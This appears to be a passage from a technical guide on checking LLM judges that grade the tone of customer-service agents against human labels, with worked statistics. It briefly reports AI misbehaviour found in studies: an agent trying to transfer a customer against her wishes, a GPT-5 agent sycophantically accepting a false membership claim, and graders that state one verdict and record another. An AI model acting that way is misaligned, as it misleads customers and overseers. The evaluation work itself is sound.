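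One advantage of yes/no criteria is that a failure points to a specific fault. They may also be easier to agree on. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, judges with two verdicts agreed with people about 20 percentage points more than judges with a third verdict for partial credit. Part of that gain is due to chance, because raters who guess agree more often with two options than with three.

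A 1 to 5 scale can show that a new version of the agent is somewhat warmer than the old one, which yes/no criteria might miss. Each point needs a description, or judges will give the same reply different scores. For warmth, the shop might describe 1 as cold or dismissive, 3 as polite but suitable for any customer, and 5 as regret that refers to this customer's problem, with descriptions for 2 and 4 as well. Song and colleagues described all five points for each style and showed the judge a sample answer that deserved a 5. Finer scales don't necessarily help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on 0 to 10.

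Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of defining a 3. The judge reads two messages and picks the better one. To rank many messages, Nguyen and colleagues turned such choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If emails A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

and after the comparison A's new rating is $R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 if the judge picked A and 0 if not. If both start at 1500 and $K$ is 32, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser drops to 1484.

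Comparison works well for choosing between two system prompts, but the shop can't use it to judge whether either message is acceptable. Run D's message would still win against "It's your own fault for leaving the parcel shut", even though both blame the customer.

Since the shop has to decide whether each message is acceptable, yes/no criteria suit it best. A short rubric could look like this:

> Read the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. Grade only the latest message. Ignore whether the refund is correct.
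>
> 1. Warm: does the message acknowledge what went wrong for this customer and express regret or sympathy? Apply this question only to the first reply to the complaint and the closing message.
> 2. Plain: would a customer who knows nothing about the shop's systems understand every sentence on first reading?
> 3. No blame: does the message avoid stating or hinting that the customer caused the damage or a delay? A neutral question about what happened is not blame.
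>
> For each question, quote the words that decide the answer. Then return pass, fail or unknown.

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension, so the shop would send each question in its own request. This takes up to three calls per message, but it makes an apology less likely to influence the verdict on blame. The quotation lets a person check a failure in seconds.

### One message or the whole conversation

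The rubric limits the question about warmth to two messages because a routine question such as "Which email address did you use for the order?" needs no sympathy. Plainness and blame matter in every message. A team therefore has to choose the unit of scoring for each criterion and decide how to combine scores from several messages.

Suppose a judge rates the tone of five messages in a conversation 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the last one is an insult. The mean is

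$$\frac{5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1}{5} = 4.2.$$

With a pass mark of 4, the conversation passes. It also ranks above a conversation of five decent messages that each score 4. The insult counts for less in a longer conversation. A single 1 after 19 messages that each score 5 still leaves a mean of 4.8. Averaging can also hide an insult within a message. Nguyen and colleagues rated each paragraph of an email from 1 to 7 and took the average, which is reasonable for describing a writer's general style but can hide one contemptuous paragraph.

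Scoring a conversation by its worst message solves this, since the minimum of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 is 1. But false alarms then add up, as they do in a gated score. A judge that wrongly fails 2 percent of good messages, each independently, will fail about a third of flawless twenty-message conversations. The shop could have a person read the flagged message before counting the conversation as a failure.

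Some faults show only in the conversation as a whole. An apology can sound warm in each message but become tiresome when the agent repeats it in the same words five times. A judge also needs the earlier messages to interpret a single one. "As I mentioned, it takes five days" is harmless the first time a customer asks for a reminder, but may sound impatient after she has explained that she can't wait. It makes sense to grade each message alongside the earlier ones, and to add one question about the whole conversation if the shop cares about repetition or gradual changes in tone.

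### Where automated scores match people's

The highest agreement comes from *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), a study of tone changes. The study generated 15,727 conversations in which a user asks a model to draft an email, LinkedIn post, tweet or greeting and then revise it five times. One label records whether the user's request calls for a change of tone, and another records whether the new text becomes more casual, more formal or neither. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same guidelines as three human annotators, agreed with their majority label, with a kappa of 0.888 on the first label and 0.930 on the second.

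These figures are far above most of the kappas for judges of written policies, but the task is easier. The first label depends on the user's request, and "Rewrite with a more casual, approachable tone" leaves little to interpret. The second has only three values, and a model wrote the texts to specification. No label records whether a message is kind or condescending.

The annotators who set the human standard corrected existing labels instead of labeling from scratch, and their agreement with one another was lower, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.763 and 0.777. A majority vote removes such differences from the final labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on descriptions of software, warns that when raters disagree, pooled labels can make a judge appear to equal or surpass people.

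Yu and colleagues' formality test gave an even better result. GPT-4o, with a definition of formality in its prompt, labelled 98.0 percent of the sentences correctly. But the test left out all sentences with an average human rating from −2.5 to 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 3.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o 1,000 of the GYAFC sentences labelled formal, and it accepted only 98 of them. They blame the dataset, in which people had rewritten informal sentences to be more formal, often just by tidying them up. Three annotators confirmed that many of the rewritten sentences were merely casual. This is a good reason to distrust the labels, but the result also shows that the 98.0 percent predicts little about less obvious text. For sentences between the extremes, the verdict depends on where someone sets the cutoff. Many of an agent's messages fall in that range, including Run D's reproach.

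Averaging scores can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.858 between human and LLM style scores for rewritten tweets, but they first averaged the scores for each of five models in each of four styles. The correlation therefore measures how well the judge compares models and styles, not how well it scores individual tweets.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose agents differ in average warmth with variance $V$, and the scores for single messages vary around each agent's average with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that this variation is unrelated between people and judge, so the judge can't identify an agent's colder messages at all. The correlation between human and judge averages over $n$ messages is then

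$$r_n = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With $V = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the correlation is 0.20 for single messages and 0.96 for averages of 100, so the judge would rank agents almost perfectly but be of little use for finding Run D.

Real ratings show some of this pattern. In Contreras's study, people rated single replies for traits such as boldness and caution, and they agreed only modestly (intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect). When scores were averaged by model, human and judge scores still had a mean correlation of 0.51, which was enough to compare models even though one person's rating of one reply was unreliable.

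Studies that score texts one at a time give mixed results. GPT-4's 0.92 on English sentiment shows that a judge can do very well when the property is as obvious as praise or complaint. Pauli and colleagues tested how well a Llama 3 judge could rate the strength of the intended style in rewrites from six collections of texts, and the correlation between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. The lowest correlation was for rewrites meant to make inappropriate arguments acceptable, probably the closest task of the six to the shop's rule against blame. Stronger current models may do better.

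## Where automated tone graders fail

### Full marks for everyone

A tone grader gives perfect scores both when there are no faults and when it misses them all. Procedure-Aware Evaluation, by Cao and colleagues, searched τ-bench runs for hidden violations and had GPT-5 judge whether all of an agent's messages used "professional, non-dismissive language". All three agents scored 1.00 on both retail and airline tasks. Each agent had 200 airline runs, so two failures would have lowered its score to 0.99. The researchers concluded that the agents met a basic requirement for deployment.

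The tone scores may be right. Commercial models rarely insult customers, and the same judge was strict on other questions, finding that Mistral-Large-3 reported data accurately in only 45 percent of its airline runs. But the criterion may also have been too weak to catch anything short of rudeness. Run D's reproach uses professional language and doesn't dismiss the complaint, so a judge could apply the criterion correctly and still pass it. The GPT-5 agent scored 1.00 even though it had tried to transfer one customer against her explicit wishes.

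The study's validation doesn't show whether the judge misses tone errors. The researchers checked errors that the judge had reported, which couldn't reveal any it had missed. They also sorted those errors by type, and none of the types was for tone.

A team can find out which explanation is right by inserting messages with known faults. It starts with conversations whose tone people have approved, replaces one agent message in each with a faulty version and leaves everything else unchanged. The judge then scores the original and altered conversations without knowing which is which. For the shop's rule against blame, the inserted sentences could range from crude to subtle:

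| Fault | Inserted sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "Anyone with any sense opens a parcel when it comes." | fail |
| Open blame | "The delay is your own fault." | fail |
| Reproach | "If you had opened the parcel on the day it came, this would have been quicker." | fail |
| Hint | "Most customers check their parcels when they arrive." | fail |
| None | "On what day did you open the parcel?" | pass |

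If the judge catches only the first two, full marks show only that the agent isn't openly rude, and the shop still can't tell whether the agent makes reproaches like Run D's. The harmless question in the last row checks that the judge doesn't fail every message about opening parcels.

The detection rate also determines how much a clean record is worth. If a judge catches a share $s$ of faulty runs and flags none of $n$ runs, the true share of faulty runs is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about

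$$\frac{3}{n \times s}.$$

For 200 runs, this limit is 1.7 percent if the judge catches 90 percent of faults and 15 percent if it catches only 10 percent. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but several attempts at the same task are not. Real faults tend to be subtler than invented ones, so the limit for a deployed agent is probably somewhat higher.

### What a transcript leaves out

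A judge that reads only transcripts can't assess how a voice agent sounds. "I'm sorry the lamp arrived broken" may sound sincere or bored over the phone, but the transcript is the same either way.

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) measured how much delivery matters in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. Actors improvised 120 replies as customer-service staff, and six commercial speech systems spoke the same words. Listeners heard two versions of a reply. Half the listeners chose the one that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the agent they would rather talk to.

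Listeners picked a synthetic voice over the actor in 19 percent of comparisons when asked which sounded more human, but in 36 percent when asked which they would rather talk to. The most popular system, Cartesia, reached 49 percent on the second question. Both versions had the same words, so a judge reading the transcripts would have had no basis for choosing between them. The listeners' preference was related to how the agent spoke, though it doesn't measure tone alone. Listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses, and they preferred to talk to agents whose pitch varied more.

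Girard and colleagues tried three programs that predict how natural people will find a recording, and none reliably predicted which agent listeners would rather talk to. All three rated the human actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human. Voices from the same system also differed about three-quarters as much as the systems themselves did, so a shop should test the particular voice its customers will hear.

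### Testing a judge that listens

Some language models accept sound directly. At Salesforce, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of recorded calls. The judge and three people scored 209 sessions from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. None of the criteria is tone as such. The closest is natural prosody, which covers pitch, rhythm, stress and emotional expressiveness. The table shows four of the eight, with rank correlations that measure how similarly two raters order the sessions:

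| Criterion | Average human score | Judge within one point of human average | Rank correlation, judge and people | Rank correlation, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 4.88 | 92.3% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 89.0% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Natural prosody | 3.94 | 67.5% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Overall fidelity | 4.38 | 43.5% | −0.01 | 0.11 |

People gave nearly every session close to 5 for accent handling, so a judge that always answered 5 would probably have come close to the same 92.3 percent. On prosody, neither the judge nor the people ranked the sessions consistently, so the study offers little support for using this judge to find calls in which an agent sounds cold.

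The 209 sessions included 57 clips that the researchers made by damaging ten good recordings in six ways, such as adding noise, inserting silence or cutting the agent off mid-sentence. They counted a fault as detected if the damaged clip scored at least one point lower than the original recording. This analysis used the eight recordings that had complete human ratings.

The clearest result came from clipping, a distortion that cuts off the loudest parts of the signal. People lowered their score for audio clarity in all eight recordings, and the judge lowered it in none. In four of the eight, the judge instead took at least a point off natural prosody and overall fidelity, where people lowered neither. A text judge could make a similar mistake by marking a message down for warmth when the agent has blamed the customer. If the shop looked only at the total, it would think the judge had caught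 the fault, even though the score for blame hadn't dropped. Tests with inserted faults should therefore compare scores criterion by criterion.

Sayyad and colleagues report that the judge was at least as sensitive as people in 45 of the 48 combinations of six faults and eight criteria. In 41 of those 45, however, the difference was too small to detect with seven or eight recordings, so the judge may still be less sensitive than people in some.

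The damaged clips also made agreement easier to measure. On the 152 ordinary conversations, the rank correlation between different people's ratings of audio clarity was 0.07, because nearly all the calls sounded fine. With the damaged clips included, the correlation was 0.47. Inserting tone faults into test conversations should help in the same way when an agent is almost always polite.

To reduce the judge's errors, Sayyad and colleagues suggest that people review any session with a clarity score below 4. That rule alone would miss clipping, which doesn't lower the judge's clarity score. They also recommend a simple signal-processing check that detects clipping directly.

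Replacing the model behind a judge can shift all its scores. After a switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one judge ordered sessions about as well as before but rated audio clarity 1.52 points lower than people did, on average. The share of sessions within one point of the human average fell to 34.9 percent. With a pass mark of 4, many calls that people considered clear would fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, came within one point of people on at least 60 percent of sessions for every criterion. A team should therefore compare the judge's scores with people's after each change of model, even if the ranking still looks right.

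### Scores that run too high

LLM judges can also give much higher scores than people do. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 telecom and retail conversations. On the study's User Experience Score, the human average was 44 to 56 percent of the judge's average, depending on the judge, the domain and how much the agent knew about the user. In one retail set-up, the human average was 0.21 and GPT-4.1's was about 0.46.

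The score covers more than tone, so it doesn't show that judges overrate tone by a factor of two. The ratios are also based on one annotator, though the other two gave similar averages. In one telecom set-up, the three averages were 0.215, 0.185 and 0.205.

Singh and colleagues don't establish why the judges were so generous. It may be because the annotators looked closely at how much effort the customer had to make. They typically spent 24 to 36 minutes on a conversation, with an ideal version alongside, and noted how often the customer had to repeat or correct something. Polite apologies for every misunderstanding may read well in a transcript but be exhausting for the customer.

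Averages also hide how a judge treats individual conversations. Suppose a person and two judges score four conversations:

| Conversation | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both judges average twice the person's score, so the published ratios would look the same for either one. The shop could correct Judge A by raising its pass mark, but no pass mark can correct Judge B, because it gives its highest score to the conversation that the person liked least.

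A single correction for every measure wouldn't work either. On two safety measures in the same telecom conversations, the human averages were about three to six times as high as the judges'. The shop would have to compare its judge's verdicts with people's separately for each criterion. Its rubric's demand for quotations should also make the judge less generous, because a generally pleasant impression is then not enough for a pass.

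### Weaker agreement in some languages

A judge that performs well in English may be less reliable in other languages. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the formality of short texts from 0 to 1. For four languages, a fluent speaker rated 30 texts as well. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals calculated for samples of that size:

| Language | Correlation, judge and person | Plausible range | Correlation, two people |
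|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.803 | 0.62 to 0.90 | not reported |
| English | 0.768 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.814 |
| Hebrew | 0.474 | 0.14 to 0.71 | 0.615 |
| Russian | 0.368 | 0.01 to 0.64 | not reported |

The gap between English and Russian is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between English and Hebrew could be chance. Some of the difference may also come from the raters, since each language had only one main rater, who was an author or an acquaintance of the authors. People also agreed less with each other in Hebrew, which explains part of the judge's lower correlation there.

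The judge's average score was within 0.10 of the person's in every language, so its errors went in both directions, and moving the pass mark wouldn't remove them. Rewording the prompt wouldn't necessarily expose them, because a judge can give stable answers and still disagree with native speakers. Kialy and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt, and the scores correlated at between 0.77 and 0.94.

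The texts were completions of openings such as "In my opinion, the movie was", which are very different from replies to complaints. They also don't test the choices that often determine politeness in customer service. German has a formal "Sie" and a familiar "du" for "you", Russian makes a similar distinction, and Japanese expresses respect through verb forms and special vocabulary. An agent that switches from "Sie" to "du" halfway through a complaint may offend the customer, but a single formality score for the conversation could hide the switch.

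Kialy and colleagues also used the judge on Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic texts, without human ratings for comparison. They warn that the judge may apply Western ideas of formality to these languages. It is unclear whether it would notice a wrong Japanese honorific or a refusal that is too direct for local customers.

A shop that serves several countries should have native speakers write the criteria and the inserted faults for each language. Translated English tests would miss some of the most important faults, because English doesn't have separate formal and familiar words for "you". In German, a text search for "du", "dich", "dir" and "dein" finds most familiar forms of address, but "Sie" is harder to search for because "sie" also means "she" or "they".

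### What judges reward

If the shop changes its tone instruction to "short and factual, no small talk", a judge may interpret the instruction correctly and still score a chattier message higher.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated what judges notice from what they reward. (The first author is not the Cao behind Procedure-Aware Evaluation.) In this study, 21 LLM judges chose the better of two responses for 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, they also said which response had more of each of 87 traits, such as warmth, politeness or verbosity. The researchers then fitted a model to each judge's choices:

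$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of trait $k$ in response A and −1 if it finds more in B. It is 0 if the judge gives no clear answer or changes its answer when the responses swap places. The weight $w_k$ is positive if the judge tends to reward the trait and negative if it tends to penalise it, and $b$ is a constant.

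The judges differed more in how they weighed traits than in how they compared responses on each trait. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the trait comparisons that both had answered consistently. This figure excludes two small judges that mostly favoured whichever response came second. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than a correct final answer, while Gemma-4-31B gave the most weight to following instructions. Empathy had one of the three largest positive weights for five of 19 judges. For Mistral-Small-24B, formatting came first and empathy second.

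Averaged over all 21 judges, the weights for several style traits had these sizes, where 1 is the average for all 87 traits:

| Trait | Average size of weight |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.62 |
| Warmth | 1.41 |
| Conciseness | 1.29 |
| Politeness | 0.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 |
| Formality | 0.72 |

These averages ignore direction, counting a judge that penalises verbosity the same as one that rewards it, so they don't show that judges generally favour long or polite text. The evidence of a reward is clearest for empathy, and only for some judges. The labels that researchers use to assess judges are also inconsistent on verbosity, with the wordier response preferred in about 79 percent of comparisons in one dataset and 27 percent in another.

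A taste for empathy would still be a problem for the shop's new style. Compare two messages:

- *Terse:* "Refund issued: 84 dollars. It will arrive within five days."
- *Effusive:* "I'm so sorry about your lamp! I completely understand how upsetting this must be. I've gone ahead and refunded your 84 dollars, and they'll be with you within five days!"

A judge might give empathy a weight of 0.6, warmth 0.4 and following instructions 0.8. It correctly rates the effusive message higher on empathy and warmth, and the terse one higher on following the instruction. With no other criteria, the effusive message's sum is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives it a 55 percent chance of winning. If empathy and warmth had no weight, its chance would be 31 percent. A team that kept whichever system prompt scored higher could gradually lead its agent to break the house style.

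The study concerns which of two responses is better overall, a judgment that depends more on taste than a narrow question about tone does. But its results suggest that describing the desired style to a judge may not be enough. All four judges agreed more often with the reference labels when given a rubric of the six most important traits for each dataset. The smallest judge's trait weights, however, moved further from those that best predicted the labels.

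Another method, reweighting, keeps the judge's answers about the traits and learns from labelled examples how much each trait should count. It raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48 to 71.97 percent and improved all 21 judges. When both methods used the same six traits, reweighting beat the rubric for three of the four judges and was almost level for the fourth.

Asking a separate question for each criterion, as the shop's rubric does, brings much of this benefit without a fitted model, because the shop then decides how much weight to give empathy. For the terse style, code can count the words, and the judge only has to decide whether the message contains small talk.

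### Sarcasm, stock sympathy and excessive agreement

None of these studies inserted sarcasm or stock phrases of sympathy, but the shop can write such tests itself. A sarcastic message often contains only friendly words. A judge might take "Well done for keeping it so safely wrapped" as praise unless it has read that the customer left the parcel unopened for a week. The test therefore has to include the earlier messages, and the harmless examples should include sincere praise. A voice agent's sarcasm may be entirely in its tone of voice, which a judge that only reads transcripts can't detect.

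Stock sympathy is hard to grade because it does express regret. "We apologise for any inconvenience this may have caused" could follow any complaint, whereas "I'm sorry the lamp arrived broken" responds to this one. The shop's original criterion requires the agent to acknowledge what went wrong for this customer, so the stock phrase should fail. Inserting both versions into the same conversation would show whether the judge distinguishes them. A judge that reads one conversation at a time also can't detect that the agent tells every customer "I completely understand your frustration". Code can find this by counting identical sentences across conversations.

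*JudgeProfile* offers some evidence about how well judges detect excessive agreement. Judges gave a clear answer about which of two responses was more sycophantic, and kept it when the responses swapped places, in only 14 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for verbosity. Many pairs probably contained little flattery or undue agreement to compare. A judge is unlikely to learn to penalise sycophancy from the reference labels, because they favoured the more sycophantic response 51.8 percent of the time.

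An agent can also agree too readily while sounding polite. In Cao and colleagues' case of a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member, GPT-5 offered her a 50-dollar certificate "as a Gold member" before looking her up, and never corrected her afterwards. A tone criterion would probably have missed this error.

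## Testing a grader against human judgement

Inserted faults show whether a judge catches the mistakes its testers thought of. To learn how often its verdicts are right on real conversations, a team has to compare them with human verdicts.

### Collecting the labels

Suppose the shop's judge has scored 1,000 conversations for tone, passing 850 and failing 150, and the staff have time to read 200. A random 200 would include only about 30 that the judge failed. The shop therefore takes 100 from each pile, and its staff return these labels:

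| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed (850 conversations, 100 read) | 91 | 9 |
| Judge failed (150 conversations, 100 read) | 27 | 73 |

After weighting, the judge caught about 110 of 186 bad conversations, or 59 percent, so its false-pass rate is 41 percent. The weights are needed because each conversation sampled from those the judge passed represents 8.5 conversations, while each one sampled from those it failed represents only 1.5. Without weighting, the judge caught 73 of 82 bad conversations, or 89 percent. Weighting also lowers the false-fail rate from 23 percent to 5 percent.

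Customer complaints and failed code checks are good places to look for more failures. These cases help improve the rubric, but they don't help estimate the two rates, because nobody knows how many ordinary conversations each one represents.

The number of bad conversations in a sample limits how precisely a team can estimate the false-pass rate. If a judge catches 12 of 20 in a random sample of bad conversations, the true share it catches could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. If it catches 60 of 100, the range is 50 to 69 percent.

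At least two people should label each conversation separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose this for a dental-hygiene coach but have not yet carried it out. They would keep a judge if they can't distinguish its agreement with experts from the experts' agreement with one another. A small sample makes that rule easy to satisfy, because almost no difference is detectable with 20 conversations. One expert can still decide the final labels, but the team should save the original ones because they are the only record of how much people disagreed.

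The team has to keep some labels unseen while it improves the rubric. Otherwise the rubric may fit the conversations it is tested on, and the error rates will look too low. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used 20 percent of their items for development and 80 percent for evaluation, and kept all items from the same article or conversation in the same set. The shop should likewise keep repeated attempts at one task together. If it revises the rubric after seeing results on the unseen labels, it needs fresh ones for the next test.

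### Where experts agree

An LLM judge can't reliably match people's answers to a question when people disagree with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) measured how well people agreed with each other and how well LLM judges agreed with people. They used 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets: short chats, Reddit posts with replies, written replies to longer accounts, and longer conversations on set topics. Each dataset had its own questions, 21 in total, with scales of three to seven points.

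Three communication experts and three language models each gave 1,050 ratings, and crowd workers gave 2,844. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. Some of the questions show where agreement was high and where it was low:

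| What the supporter did | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explored the other person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraged the other person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissed emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validated emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

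Experts agreed most about behaviour a reader can point to, such as asking a question or giving advice. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 across all 21 questions. The weakest result in the table, for dismissing someone's emotions, is the most worrying for the shop because that behaviour is probably the closest of these to blaming a customer. Newer models may do better, but the shop would have to check.

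Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median rating of all three experts, but compared each expert with only one other expert. The three-expert median is easier to match, so Gemini's median of 0.60 doesn't show that it was more reliable than an expert. A team with three labellers can make the comparison fair by setting one aside and comparing both that person and the judge with the other two.

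Experts may also be the wrong standard for some criteria. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of nine questions, crowd workers' ratings were closer to these people's ratings than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because the crowd workers and the people who had described their problems both rated generously. The shop's staff can decide what counts as blame, since they made the rule, but whether a message feels warm depends partly on the customer, so it would be worth asking some customers too.

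### One judge, two groups of people

The choice of labellers can greatly change a judge's measured agreement with humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores from the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

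A better judge would not have closed this gap. As Narayanan moved from a judge with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's did.

Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article they were reading and hardly at all on which system had summarised it, so they may have been rating the news story more than the summary. The two groups also worked under different conditions, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. The study covers one dataset and one family of judges, so it doesn't show how common such a gap is.

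People who label the shop's conversations could make a similar mistake by reacting to how angry the customer is instead of how the agent writes. The shop can use the inserted faults to test for this. If it replaces one of the agent's neutral messages with a reproach and the labels don't change, the labellers need clearer instructions. High agreement among the labellers would not rule out this mistake, since the crowd workers also agreed well with one another.

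### When judges agree with one another

A team without human labels might run several judges and trust the verdicts on which they agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested that idea with 42 judges on two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. One set has 1,182 items with three human raters each, and five of the judges scored it. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people:

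| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |

On task quality, where a reader could verify the requirements, the judges' agreement with people was 88 percent as high as people's agreement with one another. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, it was 66 and 58 percent as high, even though the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. The judges must therefore have shared some standard that the people didn't. Similar training data could explain this, but the study covers only scores and can't establish the cause.

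Making a rubric clearer can make judges agree more with each other without making their verdicts more accurate. Han and Kim had five judges from three providers score news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria and rewrote the ones the judges disagreed on most. The editor had no access to human labels.

On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. The rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95 percent interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other criteria barely affected agreement between judges, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. On the medical conversations and chat replies, neither measure changed enough to reach the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance.

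For example, judges applying the shop's rule against blame might disagree about "On what day did you open the parcel?", and an editor model might resolve the dispute by specifying that any question about the customer's actions implies blame. All the judges would then fail the question, although the shop considers it harmless. Disagreement between judges helps find such cases, but the shop has to decide what its rule means.

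In a preliminary check, Han and Kim also found that a grader can explain a reply's fault correctly and still record the wrong verdict. One medical criterion passes a reply only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. The shop's rubric carries a similar risk because it asks whether a message *avoids* blaming the customer, and a clearer definition of blame would not fix this. It would be safer to ask whether the message blames the customer and have code turn "yes" into a fail.

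### The case for panels

Several judges can still be better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges each get 10 percent of conversations wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote gets 2.8 percent wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still gets 10 percent wrong and costs three times as much as a single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier work that found panels of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

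A panel of judges worked well in one test on customer-service agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had four models judge two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 155 τ-bench tasks with four attempts each. GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse on retail tasks according to the benchmark's scoring, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, rated it 17.8 points better. The other three judges correctly rated GPT-4o worse but overstated the gap. When a pass required votes from three of the four judges, the panel's estimate of the gap was off by 0.5 points on retail tasks and 2.7 on airline tasks.

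The judges split two against two on 27 percent of conversations, however, and counting those ties as passes exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. Li tried different voting rules after seeing the judges' results, so a shop should choose its own rule using development labels and test it on unseen ones.

In other studies, the judges' errors overlapped too much for a panel to help. For coding agents, Li found that a majority vote of three judges misjudged the difference between two versions by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for single judges, though averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error to 3.0. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors made by Jev, the scoring model that returns only probabilities. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their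 errors were independent.

The Indian-language study gives the fairest picture of how much a panel improves on a single judge. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. Averaging five judges raised this to about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. For hallucinations, the projected limit is 0.43 against 0.44 for a person, a difference too small to confirm with only five judges. On task quality, two judges did better than one person. A panel is worth trying, but the shop still has to measure its false passes and false fails against human labels, as with any other grader.

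### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows a judge's error rates, it can estimate how many conversations people would have passed. Let $\theta$ be that true pass rate and $p$ the share that the judge passes. Sensitivity, $s_1$, is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and specificity, $s_0$, is the share of bad ones that it fails. The false-fail rate is therefore $1 - s_1$ and the false-pass rate $1 - s_0$. The judge's passes consist of good conversations that it passed correctly and bad ones that it missed:

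$$p = \theta s_1 + (1-\theta)(1-s_0) = (1-s_0) + \theta\,(s_1+s_0-1).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. With rounded figures for the shop's judge, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, an observed pass rate of 0.85 becomes

$$\theta = \frac{0.85 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

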